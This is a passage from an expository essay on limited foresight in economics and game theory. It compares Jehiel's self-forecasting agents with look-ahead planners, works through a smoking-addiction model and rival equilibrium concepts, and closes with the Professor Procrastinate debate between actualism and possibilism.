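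Telling the agent about the missing payoff early can reveal the difference, because the two kinds of agent behave identically until they hear about it. Suppose the agent in Lilico's tree learns, before its first move, that a forced loss of 3 follows Up, Up. If it gives no weight to anything two periods away, it still values Up, Up at 2, but it now knows that its next self will refuse to go through with the plan. Without a way to bind that self, the best it can get is 1 for Down, so it would give up as much as 1 of its payoff for a commitment. If instead it cares about every payoff equally and just couldn't see the third one, it opens with Down and has no use for a commitment.

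### When an agent should expect to change its mind

People also change course because they learn how something uncertain turned out. In this invented variation on Lilico's tree, an agent can reasonably start on a course that it may well give up. Stopping at once yields 0.8. Going on yields nothing now and leads to a choice between 0 and 2 + x, where x is 0 or −3 with equal chance. The agent learns x before it makes that choice.

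If it had to fix its second move in advance, going on and taking 2 + x would be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on average, so it would do better to stop. If it is free to choose, it takes the 2 when x is 0 and the 0 when x is −3, and going on is worth 1. It should therefore go on, even though it has an even chance of turning down the 2 that made going on attractive. In symbols, where E stands for the average over the values of x,

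E[max(0, 2 + x)] = 1, while max(0, E[2 + x]) = 0.5.

The left side is never smaller than the right, and the difference is the value of keeping the choice open. This agent doesn't break its plan, because its plan was to take 2 + x only if x turned out to be 0.

When x is −3, the agent makes the same moves as the look-ahead planner in Lilico's tree: it goes on, looks again and takes 0. But the two value going on differently. A planner that ignores whatever it can't see gives the frontier a value of 0, which is too high. It therefore values going on at 2 and would turn down even a sure 1.5 for stopping. A frontier value of −1.5 is right on average, but the planner still goes wrong because it treats its next move as settled. It values going on at 0.5, so it stops for 0.8 and gives up 0.2 on average.

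| Why the later self drops the plan | Would the earlier self approve if it knew what the later self knows? | What would the earlier self pay for? |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs the same payoffs differently | No | A commitment, if it foresees the change |
| An uncertain event has been settled | Yes, and it approves in advance | Freedom to choose later |
| It sees payoffs that were in the tree all along | Yes, if it cares about those payoffs | Nothing, because it expects no change |

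Lattimore and Hutter's agent with shifting weights, described earlier, illustrates the first row. It would give up as much as 1 unit of value, measured by its first-period weights, to bind itself.

The last row is odd because the look-ahead planner is indifferent to a commitment that can leave it worse off. It expects to follow its plan anyway, so it would pay nothing for the commitment but would see no harm in accepting it for free. In both Lilico's tree and Jehiel's, accepting it would harm the planner.

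The planner's later self isn't always the better judge, though. It sees a payoff that the earlier self missed, but it still looks ahead the same number of steps. Suppose that in Lilico's tree a forced gain of 5 follows the loss of 3. Up, Up is now worth 2 − 3 + 5 = 4, the best total available. A planner with k = 1 opens with Up, sees the loss but not the gain, and switches to Down for a total of 0. The first self would have approved of the switch if it had learned only what the second self could see, but it would have objected if it had seen the whole tree.

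### Whether a guess about the unseen part helps

Jehiel's rule of giving equal weight to every move beyond the agent's sight does not always prevent time inconsistency. It keeps the planner from going Up in Lilico's tree, but in Jehiel's own problem the planner still plans Up, Up and then switches.

The rule errs because it averages over moves the agent will not make. After Up, Down, the third choice is between 2 and −1. The agent will take the 2, but the rule enters 0.5, which is 1.5 too low. After Up, Up, the rule's value is only 0.25 too low. In general, the rule undervalues a position by the gap between its best payoff and its average payoff, so it is least accurate where a later choice matters most. Entering the best payoff at each position would give the correct totals of 3/2 and 2, and the planner would plan Up, Down and stay with it. But finding the best payoff means working out the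 third choice, which is what a planner with k = 2 does.

A guess becomes more useful if the planner also allows for learning that it was wrong. Lilico notes that Jehiel's 2001 work on repeated games models the guess at the horizon as a source of randomness. Similarly, the planner here could treat the third-period payoff as −1/2 or −1 after Up, Up, and as 2 or −1 after Up, Down, with all four combinations equally likely, and expect to know both payoffs before its second choice. The better course is then worth 2, 3/2, 2 or 1, depending on the combination, so opening with Up is worth 13/8 on average. The planner expects to switch to Down in two of the four cases.

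The planner makes the same moves as before, but its plan now provides for the switch, so the switch belongs in the second row of the table. Nothing in the problem is left to chance. The planner is uncertain only about its own third move, and it treats that uncertainty like any other. The inconsistency disappears only because the planner both makes a guess and expects to revise it.

### Smoking when young and quitting later

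Someone who smokes at twenty and quits at forty might have different tastes by then, know more about the risks, or look further ahead. Jehiel and Lilico explain the change by look-ahead length alone. An earlier version of their model is a chapter in Lilico's thesis. In each period a person smokes or doesn't, and the payoff depends on what they did in the previous two periods:

| Past two periods | Smoke now | Don't smoke now |
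|---|---|---|
| Smoked in neither | 0 | 10 |
| Smoked two periods ago but not last period | 8 | 4 |
| Smoked last period but not the one before | 11 | 3 |
| Smoked in both | 9 | 0 |

The chapter's justification for these numbers is common experience. The first cigarette makes people feel ill, the period just after starting is the most enjoyable, and quitting is miserable. A settled non-smoker gets 10 per period and a settled smoker gets 9. With full foresight and enough patience, the best course is never to smoke, and a settled smoker should quit. A smoker who quits gets 0 in the first period, 4 in the second and 10 in each period after that, instead of 9 throughout. Quitting therefore loses 14 over the first two periods, which the smoker then recovers at 1 per period.

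The person in the model is a self-forecaster. The chapter compares two rules, always smoking and never smoking, each followed regardless of past behavior, and asks whether someone who correctly expects to follow a rule would want to follow it now. With a look-ahead length of k = 1, always smoking meets this condition and never smoking does not. For example, someone who has just started expects 11 + 0 from smoking once more and then stopping, but 3 + 4 from stopping now. With k = 2, the results are reversed. More generally, if payoffs depend on the last m periods, any look-ahead length of at least m supports never smoking and rules out always smoking. Today's choice no longer affects payoffs after m further smoke-free periods, so looking further ahead adds the same amount to both options. Jehiel and Lilico suggest that young people look less far ahead, and that their look-ahead lengthens unexpectedly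 as they grow older.

This is a case of the third reason, but the smoker's horizon gets longer as well as moving forward in time. The smoker also breaks no plan, because when young they correctly predicted that they would smoke in the next period and did not look far enough ahead to consider whether to quit years later.

The payoffs support a weaker conclusion than the story suggests, because each choice depends on what the person expects to do later. A non-smoker with k = 1 who follows the smoking rule expects to start next period if they don't start now. They start now because that brings 0 + 11 = 11, while waiting brings 10 + 0 = 10. Two smoke-free periods would have brought 20. A settled smoker with k = 2 who follows the abstaining rule expects to quit next period if they don't quit now. They quit now because that brings 0 + 4 + 10 = 14, while waiting brings 9 + 0 + 4 = 13. Smoking throughout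 would bring 27. The longer view therefore makes quitting now better than quitting next period, but not better than continuing to smoke.

A third rule, which the chapter doesn't consider, is to abstain after two smoke-free periods and otherwise smoke. It passes the same test with both k = 1 and k = 2. Someone who follows it never starts if they have never smoked and never quits if they already smoke, so a longer view changes nothing in either case. A look-ahead planner that has never smoked doesn't start either, because abstaining brings the highest total over a look-ahead of any length. If it already smokes, it quits only when k reaches 16. The explanation therefore needs a self-forecaster whose forecasts switch from one rule to the other as its view lengthens.

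A second set of payoffs in Lilico's thesis reduces this dependence somewhat. With k = 1, both rules pass, but only the smoking rule passes if the person chooses this period's and next period's moves together. After one period of smoking, for example, smoking for two more periods yields 14 + 7 = 21, while abstaining for two periods yields 6 + 10 = 16.

#### Rival explanations and the evidence

Becker and Murphy's 1988 rational-addiction model also makes the payoff from smoking depend on past smoking, but its smokers foresee all the consequences and discount them exponentially. They smoke because they judge that the pleasure outweighs all the drawbacks, including being addicted later. If they quit, either they had planned to or something has changed, such as the price. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to this model by applying one extra discount to everything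 after the present. A naive smoker in their version keeps planning to quit soon, while a sophisticated one looks for ways to make future smoking less attractive.

All three explanations allow smokers to look ahead to some extent, and there is evidence that smokers do. Gruber and Köszegi used monthly American birth records, which include how much the mother smoked, and found that smoking fell after a state enacted a cigarette tax increase but before the increase took effect. This counts against complete short-sightedness. But the gap was usually a few months at most, so people who see only a few years ahead, as young people do in Jehiel and Lilico's account, could respond the same way.

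Commitments are more informative. Gruber and Köszegi cite smokers who bet with others that they will quit, and an experiment in which people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over a daily limit. Someone with exponential weights and full foresight would have no reason to do this. A self-forecaster sometimes would, but in the first payoff table the wrong people have that reason. With k = 1, a non-smoker who expects to start would give up as much as 20 − 11 = 9 in payoff to rule this out. A settled smoker expects 18 from carrying on and 4 from quitting, so they would give up nothing to be made to quit. With k = 2, the smoker who quits under the abstaining rule would give up as much as 27 − 14 = 13 for a commitment to go on smoking. Present bias fits the bets and torn dollar bills better.

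It also does better with young smokers' predictions. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of these had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue. These figures are evidence against the self-forecaster only if young people look at least five years ahead, because the model doesn't cover anything beyond that horizon. Gruber and Köszegi are more cautious about adults, whose repeated failures to quit might partly be experiments to find out how hard quitting is.

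Later evidence gives more support to the idea that something changes with age. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, analysed yearly data on Russian smokers and found no sign of present bias at any age. But their estimates imply a yearly discount factor of 0.54 for smokers aged 21 or under and 0.97 for those aged 30 to 65. At those rates, a payoff five years away has about 5 percent of its weight for the younger group and about 85 percent for the older group. The estimate for the younger group is the ratio of two imprecise price effects, although a simpler version of the model gave almost the same figure. Piccoli and Tiezzi point out that yearly data can miss a present bias that operates from one day to the next.

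A steep discount factor leads to much the same behaviour as a short horizon, so we can't tell from consumption data whether young smokers fail to foresee the later payoffs or foresee them and don't care. The distinction matters for policy because if people see the consequences and give them little weight, describing them again should change little. In Jehiel and Lilico's model, by contrast, the young need a longer view of their own future behaviour, and information about the health risks won't necessarily give them one.

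### Agents that know they do not see everything

Economists distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. An uncertain agent can list what might happen and assign a probability to each possibility. An agent is unaware of a possibility if it is missing from the agent's picture of the problem, so the agent assigns it no probability, not even 0. If such a possibility occurs, economists call it an unforeseen contingency.

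Models of limited foresight differ on whether agents know that their foresight is limited. Lilico observes that in some models, agents don't understand that the problem continues past their horizon. He thinks the look-ahead planner is best suited to one-person problems with a last date, in which the agent is unaware of its limited foresight. Such an agent has no reason to expect to revise its plan. Jehiel's self-forecaster, by contrast, knows that its foresight is limited.

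An agent could also know that its view is short without having learned anything about its later moves. Unlike the agent with the random x, it can't calculate the value of keeping a choice open, because it has no list of possibilities to average over. It can still compare some moves without using probabilities. Suppose two opening moves have the same immediate payoff, but one leads to a forced payoff of 2 and the other to a choice between 2 and 0. If the same unseen consequences follow the 2 in both cases, the second opening can't be worse, and it is better if those consequences include a loss of more than 2 and no loss follows the 0. But the agent can't use this argument to work out how much payoff to give up for the extra option.

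An agent can get part of the answer from a record of its own past choices. In the example with the random x, an agent that had noticed only that it takes the 2 half the time would value going on at ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. This is correct because nothing further followed the 2 when the agent took it. If x were 1 or −3 instead, the agent would still take the 2 half the time and value going on at 1, but going on would be worth 1.5.

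An agent that notices it never carries out the second step of its plans might conclude that it needs a way to commit itself to them. That would be right for Lattimore and Hutter's agent with shifting weights, but a mistake for the look-ahead planner that has already gone Up in Lilico's tree, because the plan runs into the forced loss. To tell which case it is in, the agent has to check whether the course it is about to reject contains a payoff that was missing from the original plan.

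## Games in which a player predicts others correctly and itself wrongly

In a one-person problem, an agent can misjudge only its own behaviour. A player in a game also has to predict other people, so a theory of limited foresight must specify how accurately it predicts them and itself. In Jehiel's equilibrium, every player correctly predicts everyone's behaviour, including its own. In the rival concept, every player correctly predicts the others but plans its own later moves and may not follow that plan, so it can be wrong about its own behaviour.

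### Correct forecasts of everyone

*Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) defines its equilibrium for two players who take turns forever. Player 1 moves in odd periods and player 2 in even ones, each choosing from a finite set of actions. An action stays in force until the same player's next turn, so each period's payoffs depend on both players' latest actions. For example, if player 1 chooses D in period 5, the payoffs in that period depend on D and the action player 2 chose in period 4, while the payoffs in period 6 depend on D and player 2's new action.

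Before moving, a player with look-ahead length k forecasts the k moves that would follow each action it might take. The first of these moves is the opponent's, the second is its own, and so on in turn. Call the forecast after action a f(a), and let b be the opponent's latest action. The player chooses the action a that maximises

V(b, a, f(a)),

where V is its total payoff over the current period and the next k, discounted if the player discounts. Two strategies form a limited foresight equilibrium if both players always choose in this way and every forecast f(a) matches the moves that the strategies would in fact produce after a.

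The match must hold even for actions that the player never takes. Suppose the forced loss in Lilico's tree is 1 instead of 3. An agent with k = 1 that opened with Up would then go Up again, because 2 − 1 is better than 0. If it wrongly believed that it would go Down after that first Up, it would value opening with Up at 0, open with Down for 1, and never discover its mistake. In his 1998 paper, Jehiel calls an equilibrium "self-confirming" if its forecasts need to be right only along the path of actual play. The agent's mistaken belief meets this weaker condition, but not the requirement that forecasts also be right off that path.

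An equilibrium of this kind always exists, and we can construct it backwards. Suppose we know which moves would follow each possible action in period t. We can then work out how the player who moves in period t would respond to each action in period t − 1, and therefore which moves would follow those actions. We repeat this step for earlier and earlier periods. Because there are only finitely many possible lists of forecasts, the procedure eventually returns to a list it has already produced, and then it cycles. Running this cycle forward forever gives an equilibrium. If no player is ever exactly indifferent, every equilibrium is cyclical in this sense. Jehiel gives a limit on the length of the cycle that depends only on the two look-ahead lengths and the numbers of actions. He also shows that the players' memory capacity does not affect the set of equilibria.

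### When a longer view lowers a player's payoff

An example from Jehiel's 1995 article, which Jehiel retells in his 2003 paper, produces a short cycle and a surprising result. The payoffs are the ones that earlier served for a single exchange, but now the players receive them in every period (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2's action is L | Player 2's action is R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action is U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
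| Player 1's action is D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2 has k = 1 throughout. Suppose first that player 1 has k = 0 and considers only the current period. It answers L with D, which gives it 3 rather than 1, and R with U, which gives it 2 rather than 1. When player 2 faces D, it therefore gets 5 + 5 = 10 over two periods from playing L and 6 + 2 = 8 from playing R. It plays L every time, and player 1 earns 3 in every period.

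Now suppose player 1 has a look-ahead length of k = 1, so it takes player 2's next move into account. Suppose also that it expects player 2 to play L next, whatever player 1 does. When player 1 faces R, U gives it 2 + 1 = 3 and D gives it 1 + 3 = 4, so it plays D. One move earlier, player 2 can therefore get 6 + 6 = 12 by playing R, compared with 10 by playing L.

If player 1 instead expects R next, it answers R with U, because 2 + 2 is better than 1 + 1. One move earlier, player 2 then prefers L, because it yields 10 rather than 8. So player 2 must alternate between L and R. In equilibrium, player 1 always plays D. Player 1's average payoff falls from 3 to 2, and player 2's rises from 5 to 5.5. Jehiel notes that perfect foresight would give player 1 the same result as k = 1.

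Player 1 always plays D in both cases, but it would respond to R differently. With the shorter view, it would switch to U, which deters player 2 from playing R. With the longer view, it knows that L is coming next anyway, so it stays with D, and player 2 takes advantage by playing R. Player 1's payoff falls because the longer view changes its response to R, a move player 2 never makes while player 1's view is short.

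Nau's search pathology comes instead from errors in a program's frontier estimates. Some researchers have proposed treating those estimates as uncertain, which reduces the damage. Player 1 has no such errors. Its forecasts are correct and it chooses the best action given them, but it earns less because player 2 responds to the change in player 1's reasoning.

In two-player zero-sum games, a player with perfect foresight does at least as well as a short-sighted one if the opponent also has perfect foresight. Jehiel considers this a weak argument for looking further ahead, because it doesn't cover small increases in foresight or short-sighted opponents.

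Neither player in this example has to forecast its own moves. When players alternate, a player's next turn is two periods away, so with k = 1 it sees only the opponent's reply. The look-ahead planner and the self-forecaster would therefore make the same choice. In alternating games, they can differ only when k is at least 2. Lilico notes more generally that a player's plans cannot become inconsistent if it has no further move within its horizon.

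### Correct forecasts of the other player only

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, set two approaches to limited foresight side by side, one close to Jehiel's and one in which players plan their own moves. Lilico's thesis gives formal definitions of both for games in which one or two players may move at the same time and chance may also play a part. A simplified notation brings out the single difference between them. For a player about to move, let

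- a be its present move,
- m be a rule for its own later moves within sight,
- o be a rule for the other player's moves within sight, and
- F(a, m, o) be its expected total payoff up to the horizon.

Let m* and o* be the rules that the two players will actually follow. In a limited foresight equilibrium, the player chooses

a to maximise F(a, m*, o*).

In a naive limited-foresight equilibrium, it chooses

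a and m together to maximise F(a, m, o*).

Whichever condition is used, it must hold for every player at every position, on or off the path. Both conditions use the other player's true rule, o*. The first also uses the player's own true rule, while the second lets the player fill in whichever of its own later moves look best now and does not require m to equal m*.

Lilico states in Proposition 3.1 that a naive equilibrium need not be a limited foresight equilibrium, or vice versa. His one-person tree is enough to prove this. With k = 1, the agent goes Up first and Down at the second choice in the only naive equilibrium, but goes Down at both choices in the only limited foresight equilibrium.

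By Proposition 3.2, a naive equilibrium in which the players always keep their plans is also a limited foresight equilibrium. If a and m together are the best pair, a must be the best present move given m. If the player also keeps its plan, m is the same as m*, so a is the best present move given m*, which is Jehiel's condition. In the variation with a forced loss of 1, the planner intends Up, Up and carries it out. The self-forecaster correctly expects to go Up again, values opening with Up at 2, and also plays Up twice.

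The converse fails because a move can be best given the player's later behaviour without being part of the plan that looks best. In Lilico's original tree, Down is the best opening for an agent that will go Down at the second choice, but the plan Up, Up looks better to an agent that believes it can choose both moves now. This gap wouldn't arise under full foresight in a problem with a last date. The later self would judge the remaining payoffs as the earlier self does, so if no single change of move helped at any position, no combination of changes would help either. With a moving horizon, the later self counts payoffs that the earlier self left out.

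### An opponent who knows the player better

In a game invented here for illustration, a naive planner, A, faces another player, B. In period 1, A can stop or go on. If A goes on, B can block or pass in period 2. If B passes, A chooses X or Y in period 3. X gives A a payoff of 2 at once, followed by an unavoidable loss of 3 in period 4.

| Course | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 1 | 0 |
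| A goes on, B blocks | 0 | 1 |
| A goes on, B passes, A chooses X | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| A goes on, B passes, A chooses Y | 0 | 3 |

A has k = 2, so in period 1 it sees as far as period 3 and does not see the loss. In the naive equilibrium, A rightly expects B to pass and plans to choose X for a total of 2. Stopping would give it only 1, so it continues. B passes because it rightly expects A to choose Y, which will give B 3 rather than the 1 it could get by blocking. In period 3, A sees the loss and chooses Y instead of X. A ends with 0 and B with 3.

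A self-forecaster in A's place would expect a pass, followed by its own choice of Y. It would value going on at 0, so it would stop and get 1.

A expects B to pass and expects itself to choose X, but B would do better to block if A were going to choose X. B passes only because it expects A to choose Y. If A knew B's payoffs and asked why B was going to pass, it could work out its own next move. Rubinstein objected to this approach because the player takes the other players' plans as known although "he does not know his own moves". He also objected to the first approach because a player there takes its own future behaviour as given when it could influence that behaviour.

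Rubinstein's book contains a two-player case in which the mistake never ends and both players gain from it. Two people take turns deciding whether to give. A player who gives loses 2 and the other gains 3, while both get 0 if the player refuses. The game has a small chance of ending after each turn. Both players have k = 2 and follow the same rule, which is to give until someone refuses and then always refuse.

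A planner that has seen only giving so far expects the other player to give next if it gives now. It plans to give now, receive, and then refuse, for a total of −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. Refusing now would lead the other player to refuse too, for a total of 0, so the planner gives. At its next turn it makes the same calculation and gives again, still intending to refuse the time after. The other player correctly expects it to keep giving, and the planner never carries out the profitable refusal it plans.

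With the same look-ahead length, a self-forecaster would correctly expect to give again at its next turn. It would value giving now at −2 + 3 − 2 = −1 and refuse, so Rubinstein points out that these strategies are not an equilibrium under the first approach. This refusal depends on the look-ahead length. With k = 1, giving is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to the self-forecaster, and with k = 3 it is worth −2 + 3 − 2 + 3 = 2, ignoring the small chance that the game ends, so it would give in both cases. With k = 2, it refuses because it counts its second payment but not the return that follows.

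The case with k = 3 also illustrates Lilico's second proposition. The planner can now see that if it refuses at its next turn, it will not receive the gift after that. Giving twice is worth 2, while giving once and then refusing is worth −2 + 3 = 1. It therefore plans to give both times and does so, which means the naive equilibrium is also a limited foresight equilibrium.

### Replies to Rubinstein's objection

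Lilico thinks the objection is well made and adds to it. In a naive equilibrium, each player predicts the other correctly, even though the other may be wrong about itself. He asks where a player could get better information about someone else than that person has. He also doubts that the word "equilibrium" suits players who change their minds and may regret their choices, though he concedes that an equilibrium doesn't strictly rule out either.

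B can sometimes predict A's later move better than A could in period 1 because B looks from a later position, even if both have the same look-ahead length. If B also has k = 2, it can see period 4 when it moves in period 2. It sees that X leads to a loss and can work out that A will choose Y, given what A will see by then. An opponent with a longer look-ahead could have the same advantage from the start. But differences in how far ahead the players can see don't explain every naive equilibrium. If B had k = 1, it would see A's payoffs of 2 for X and 0 for Y, just as A did in period 1, and it would still have to predict Y under the definition.

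A's knowledge of B is harder to explain. A can't deduce that B will pass from what it sees, since it would first have to predict its own choice of Y. It might have noticed that people in B's position pass, without knowing why. That belief is coherent, and people hold many like it. But a record of past games in which B passed would also show A choosing Y every time, so A would have to ignore half of the record. It might do this if it regarded B's move as a fact to predict and its own as a decision still to make. In that case, the naive concept describes people who use past games to predict others' moves but not their own, and its defenders would need evidence that people do this.

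One could instead remove the asymmetry by allowing only naive equilibria in which the players keep all their plans, but Lilico shows that there may be none. In his tree where the agent gains by putting off a stop, the only best opening plan for k = 1 is to continue once and then stop. The agent breaks this plan in the next round. It keeps the new plan it makes then, but it has already broken the first, so no equilibrium meets the stricter definition.

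Lilico responds by restricting his concept, as mentioned earlier, to one-person problems with a last date and an agent unaware of its limited foresight. This removes the question of who understands whom, but it also means the concept no longer covers chess, bargaining or any other interaction. He finds Jehiel's concept most convincing for players who repeat the same game indefinitely and can learn, and he concludes that neither concept is really satisfactory for games with several players and a last date. He suggests that the look-ahead methods of artificial intelligence might do better where learning may be incomplete.

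The invented game has a last date and two players, so it falls into the class that Lilico leaves open. It still supports the limited conclusion that the naive concept needs a justification for combining a correct forecast of B with an incorrect forecast of A, when the first forecast depends on the second. A's error about itself doesn't make its behaviour impossible, since people can act on inconsistent beliefs.

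### Models in which players can misjudge one another

Most later work on limited foresight no longer requires players' forecasts of others to be correct. A player can therefore be wrong about others as well as itself, which removes Rubinstein's asymmetry in a different way from Jehiel's.

The simplest version applies backward induction to whatever the player can see. Davide Grossi and Paolo Turrini proposed it in 2012 as "sight-compatible backwards induction". At each turn, the player solves the visible part of the game as though the others saw the same part, makes the first move of that solution, and solves again at its next turn. In the invented game, suppose A takes the payoffs it can see at face value. It would expect to choose X in period 3, and therefore expect B to block in period 2. Going on would then be worth 0, so A would stop for 1. A would be wrong about both B and itself, but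 the two errors would be consistent with each other, and it would make the same first move as the self-forecaster.

This procedure is easy to confuse with Jehiel's definition. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz (2013), in *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game*, adapt his concept to finite games such as dominoes. Their definition keeps his requirement that forecasts be correct on and off the path, including forecasts of the player's own actions. But they construct their solutions by solving the visible part of the game afresh at each turn and joining the moves together. In Lilico's tree, a player following this method would choose Up while forecasting a second Up, then choose Down, which violates the requirement. They also claim that looking further ahead benefits a player in their class of games because those games end. A last date doesn't guarantee this, since in Lilico's tree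 an agent with k = 0 earns more than one with k = 1.

In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, Rampal (2022) uses almost the same name as Jehiel for a different concept. Players in a finite game have different possible levels of foresight and are uncertain about their opponents' levels. An equilibrium specifies how a short-sighted player's strategy and its beliefs about the opponents' foresight develop as it moves through the game. A player can therefore infer something about how far an opponent sees from that opponent's moves. In Jehiel's concept, by contrast, a player has already learned what both it and the others will do within its horizon. Rampal applies the model to experimental results on bargaining and on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue.

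Turrini (2018), in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, goes furthest in describing players' beliefs about what others can foresee. A player has beliefs about what each later mover will be able to see, about what that mover believes the next one will see, and so on. It chooses a best response to the moves these beliefs lead it to expect. In Turrini's example, Ann moves first, Bob second and Charles third. Ann thinks that Charles will notice only the outcome she likes best. She also thinks that Bob expects Charles to notice only a different outcome, which Bob likes. She therefore expects Bob to let Charles move, so she lets Bob move. Turrini proves that every game of this kind has a solution and, for finite games, gives an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in the number of positions.

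A player's beliefs have to satisfy two conditions. The player must be right about what it can see now, and it can't believe that a later mover sees any part of the game that it doesn't see itself. The second condition makes sense for opponents, since a player can hardly describe what someone else sees in a region hidden from it, but it also applies when the later mover is the same player. A player who will see further at its next turn therefore can't take this into account, and it predicts its next move as though its view would still end where it ends now. Turrini mentions an optional extra condition, under which a player believes that it will consider at least as much at its next turn as it does now. This stops the player from underestimating what it will consider within the region it already sees, but it still can't anticipate seeing beyond that region.

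Turrini's players therefore treat themselves as look-ahead planners do. They explore some continuations from a frontier position at random to the end of the game and average the results, which is a better way to judge the position than ignoring everything beyond it. In the invented game, any exploration after X would reach the forced loss, so A would value X correctly and stop. In Jehiel's one-person problem, averaging over all the continuations amounts to his equal-weight rule, so a player with k = 1 would still abandon its plan.

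## Whether an agent may treat its own later choices as given

The self-forecaster avoids the look-ahead planner's mistake by treating its own later moves as facts to predict. Rubinstein objected that these moves are still its own, so it could influence them. He made the point in a single sentence, but we can spell it out as an argument:

1. A self-forecaster chooses only its present move and takes its later moves as given.
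2. It can influence its later moves.
3. An agent that takes as given something it can influence may miss a better course.
4. So a self-forecaster may miss a better course.

An agent can act only in the present, so the argument depends on what "influence" means. The present move influences later ones by determining which choice the agent faces next. Jehiel's concept already accounts for this, because the agent has a separate forecast for each move it might make now. The agent will also be free to choose at the later date, but it can't use that freedom yet. The objection holds only if there is a third kind of influence, in which the agent decides now what to do at a later position and then does it because of that decision.

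One of Rubinstein's examples shows what an agent can lose without this kind of influence. In each period the agent can take a payoff or leave it for good. The payoffs grow, say from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and the problem has a small chance of ending after any period. The agent does best to take every payoff. But suppose it has k = 1 and takes a payoff only if it has just left an odd number of them in a row. It then leaves the 2, takes the 4, leaves the 8, takes the 16, and so on.

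This behaviour meets Jehiel's condition. If the agent took the 2, it would leave the 4, for a total of 2 over the two periods it can see. If it leaves the 2, it will take the 4, which is then its best choice because leaving the 4 as well would lead it to leave the 8.

Taking every payoff also meets the condition. An agent that expects to take the 4 either way gets 6 by taking the 2 as well and only 4 by leaving it. The first agent therefore gives up every other payoff only because it expects to behave that way. In Lilico's tree, by contrast, the forced loss of 3 gives the agent a good reason to refuse the second Up.

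### Lilico's answer

Lilico thinks Rubinstein's objection is slightly misplaced. He describes another agent, which controls all its moves up to the horizon but has learned which of its plans it would abandon. It ignores those plans, perhaps without knowing why they fail, and chooses the best of the rest. In his tree, it rules out (Up, Up) and compares (Up, Down), worth 0, with Down, worth 1. It goes Down, as the self-forecaster does.

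Lilico proves that this agent and the self-forecaster always have the same equilibria. In the notation used earlier for the two equilibria, where m is the player's rule for its own later moves and m* the rule it will actually follow, the new agent chooses

a and m together to maximise F(a, m, o*), subject to m = m*.

The constraint leaves only one possible m, so the agent has only its present move, a, left to choose. It therefore maximises F(a, m*, o*), which is Jehiel's condition. (Lilico's own proof goes through a remark that this agent's choices also satisfy the naive concept. His tree is a counterexample, since the naive agent goes Up there, but the result doesn't need the remark.)

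The equivalence shows that Jehiel's concept doesn't require us to think of a person as a series of separate selves. It answers Rubinstein less well, because the new agent still takes as given that it would abandon certain plans, even though it no longer takes its later moves as given. In the example with growing payoffs, an agent that follows the alternating rule leaves the next payoff whenever it has just taken one, so it would abandon a plan to take both the 2 and the 4. It therefore ignores that plan and leaves the 2, as before.

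Lilico sees two other difficulties. An agent may find it hard to learn which plans it would abandon, and those plans are not always worse. In his tree, for example, the planner gains by putting off a stop.

He therefore refines Jehiel's concept. A player chooses one or more moves together, starting with the present one, and forecasts its later moves up to the limit of its sight. The number of moves it chooses together is its planning horizon. A player with a horizon of 1 is an ordinary self-forecaster, and one whose horizon covers everything it can see is a look-ahead planner that keeps its plans. The refined concept uses the longest planning horizon over which players never change their minds. Because the horizon can always shrink to 1, the refined concept has an equilibrium whenever Jehiel's does.

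In the example with growing payoffs, the player can choose two moves together. Its best plan is to take both payoffs, and it never has a reason to change that plan, so the alternating rule is no longer an equilibrium. In Lilico's first tree and in Jehiel's, an agent that chose two moves together would plan Up, Up and then abandon the plan. Its planning horizon therefore shrinks to 1, and it goes Down in both trees, as it did before the refinement.

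Lilico considers this a full response to Rubinstein. He argues that a player who later changes a planned move had never settled it, so the player could only have forecast it. On this view, the refined player controls everything it can. This deals with the example in which the only obstacle was an expectation. But when the planning horizon shrinks to 1, the player again takes its later moves as given, and someone who thinks it could resolve to keep its plan will still object.

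Lilico also argues that players have a reason to settle their moves early, because doing so can save effort. He considers a problem with two rounds of choices and six payoffs, each either 0 or 1, and measures effort by the number of states in a simple machine that checks payoffs one at a time until it can recommend an action. A machine that finds the best first move needs seven states. A player that waits also needs a three-state machine for each of the two choices it might face next, which makes thirteen states in all. A single machine that settles the whole plan at the outset needs no more than eleven. Lilico notes that waiting takes less effort if effort depends only on the largest machine used, since that machine has seven states when the player waits and eleven when it settles the whole plan at the outset.

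### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s. In a well-known example, someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. His best option is to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it, although nothing prevents him, and the student will get no job. If he declines, the student will find a less helpful reviewer and get a second-rate job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986.

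His options have the same order as those that an agent with k = 1 sees at the start of Lilico's tree or Jehiel's:

| | Professor Procrastinate | Visible payoff in either tree |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Accept and write the review | Up, Up: 2 |
| Second | Decline | Down: 1 |
| Worst, but what would follow the first step | Accept and don't write it | Up, Down: 0 |

According to actualism, what a person ought to do now depends partly on what they would do later, so Procrastinate ought to decline the review because he would not write it. According to possibilism, it depends on what they could do later, so he ought to accept because he could write it. The self-forecaster reasons like an actualist. The look-ahead planner makes the first move that a possibilist would recommend, but does so because it wrongly believes that it will follow through. A possibilist thinks Procrastinate ought to accept even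 if he knows that he won't write the review.

Critics of possibilism point out that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. In a harsher version of the case, the student will commit suicide without a job offer, and possibilism still requires Procrastinate to accept. In Christopher Woodard's version, which leaves out duties to other people, Smith would gain most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but he is nervous about flying and would not board. It is hard to believe that he should buy the ticket anyway. Possibilists reply that Smith ought to buy the ticket and fly, but that, given that he won't fly, he ought not to buy it. This distinction is reasonable, but the self-forecaster needs only the
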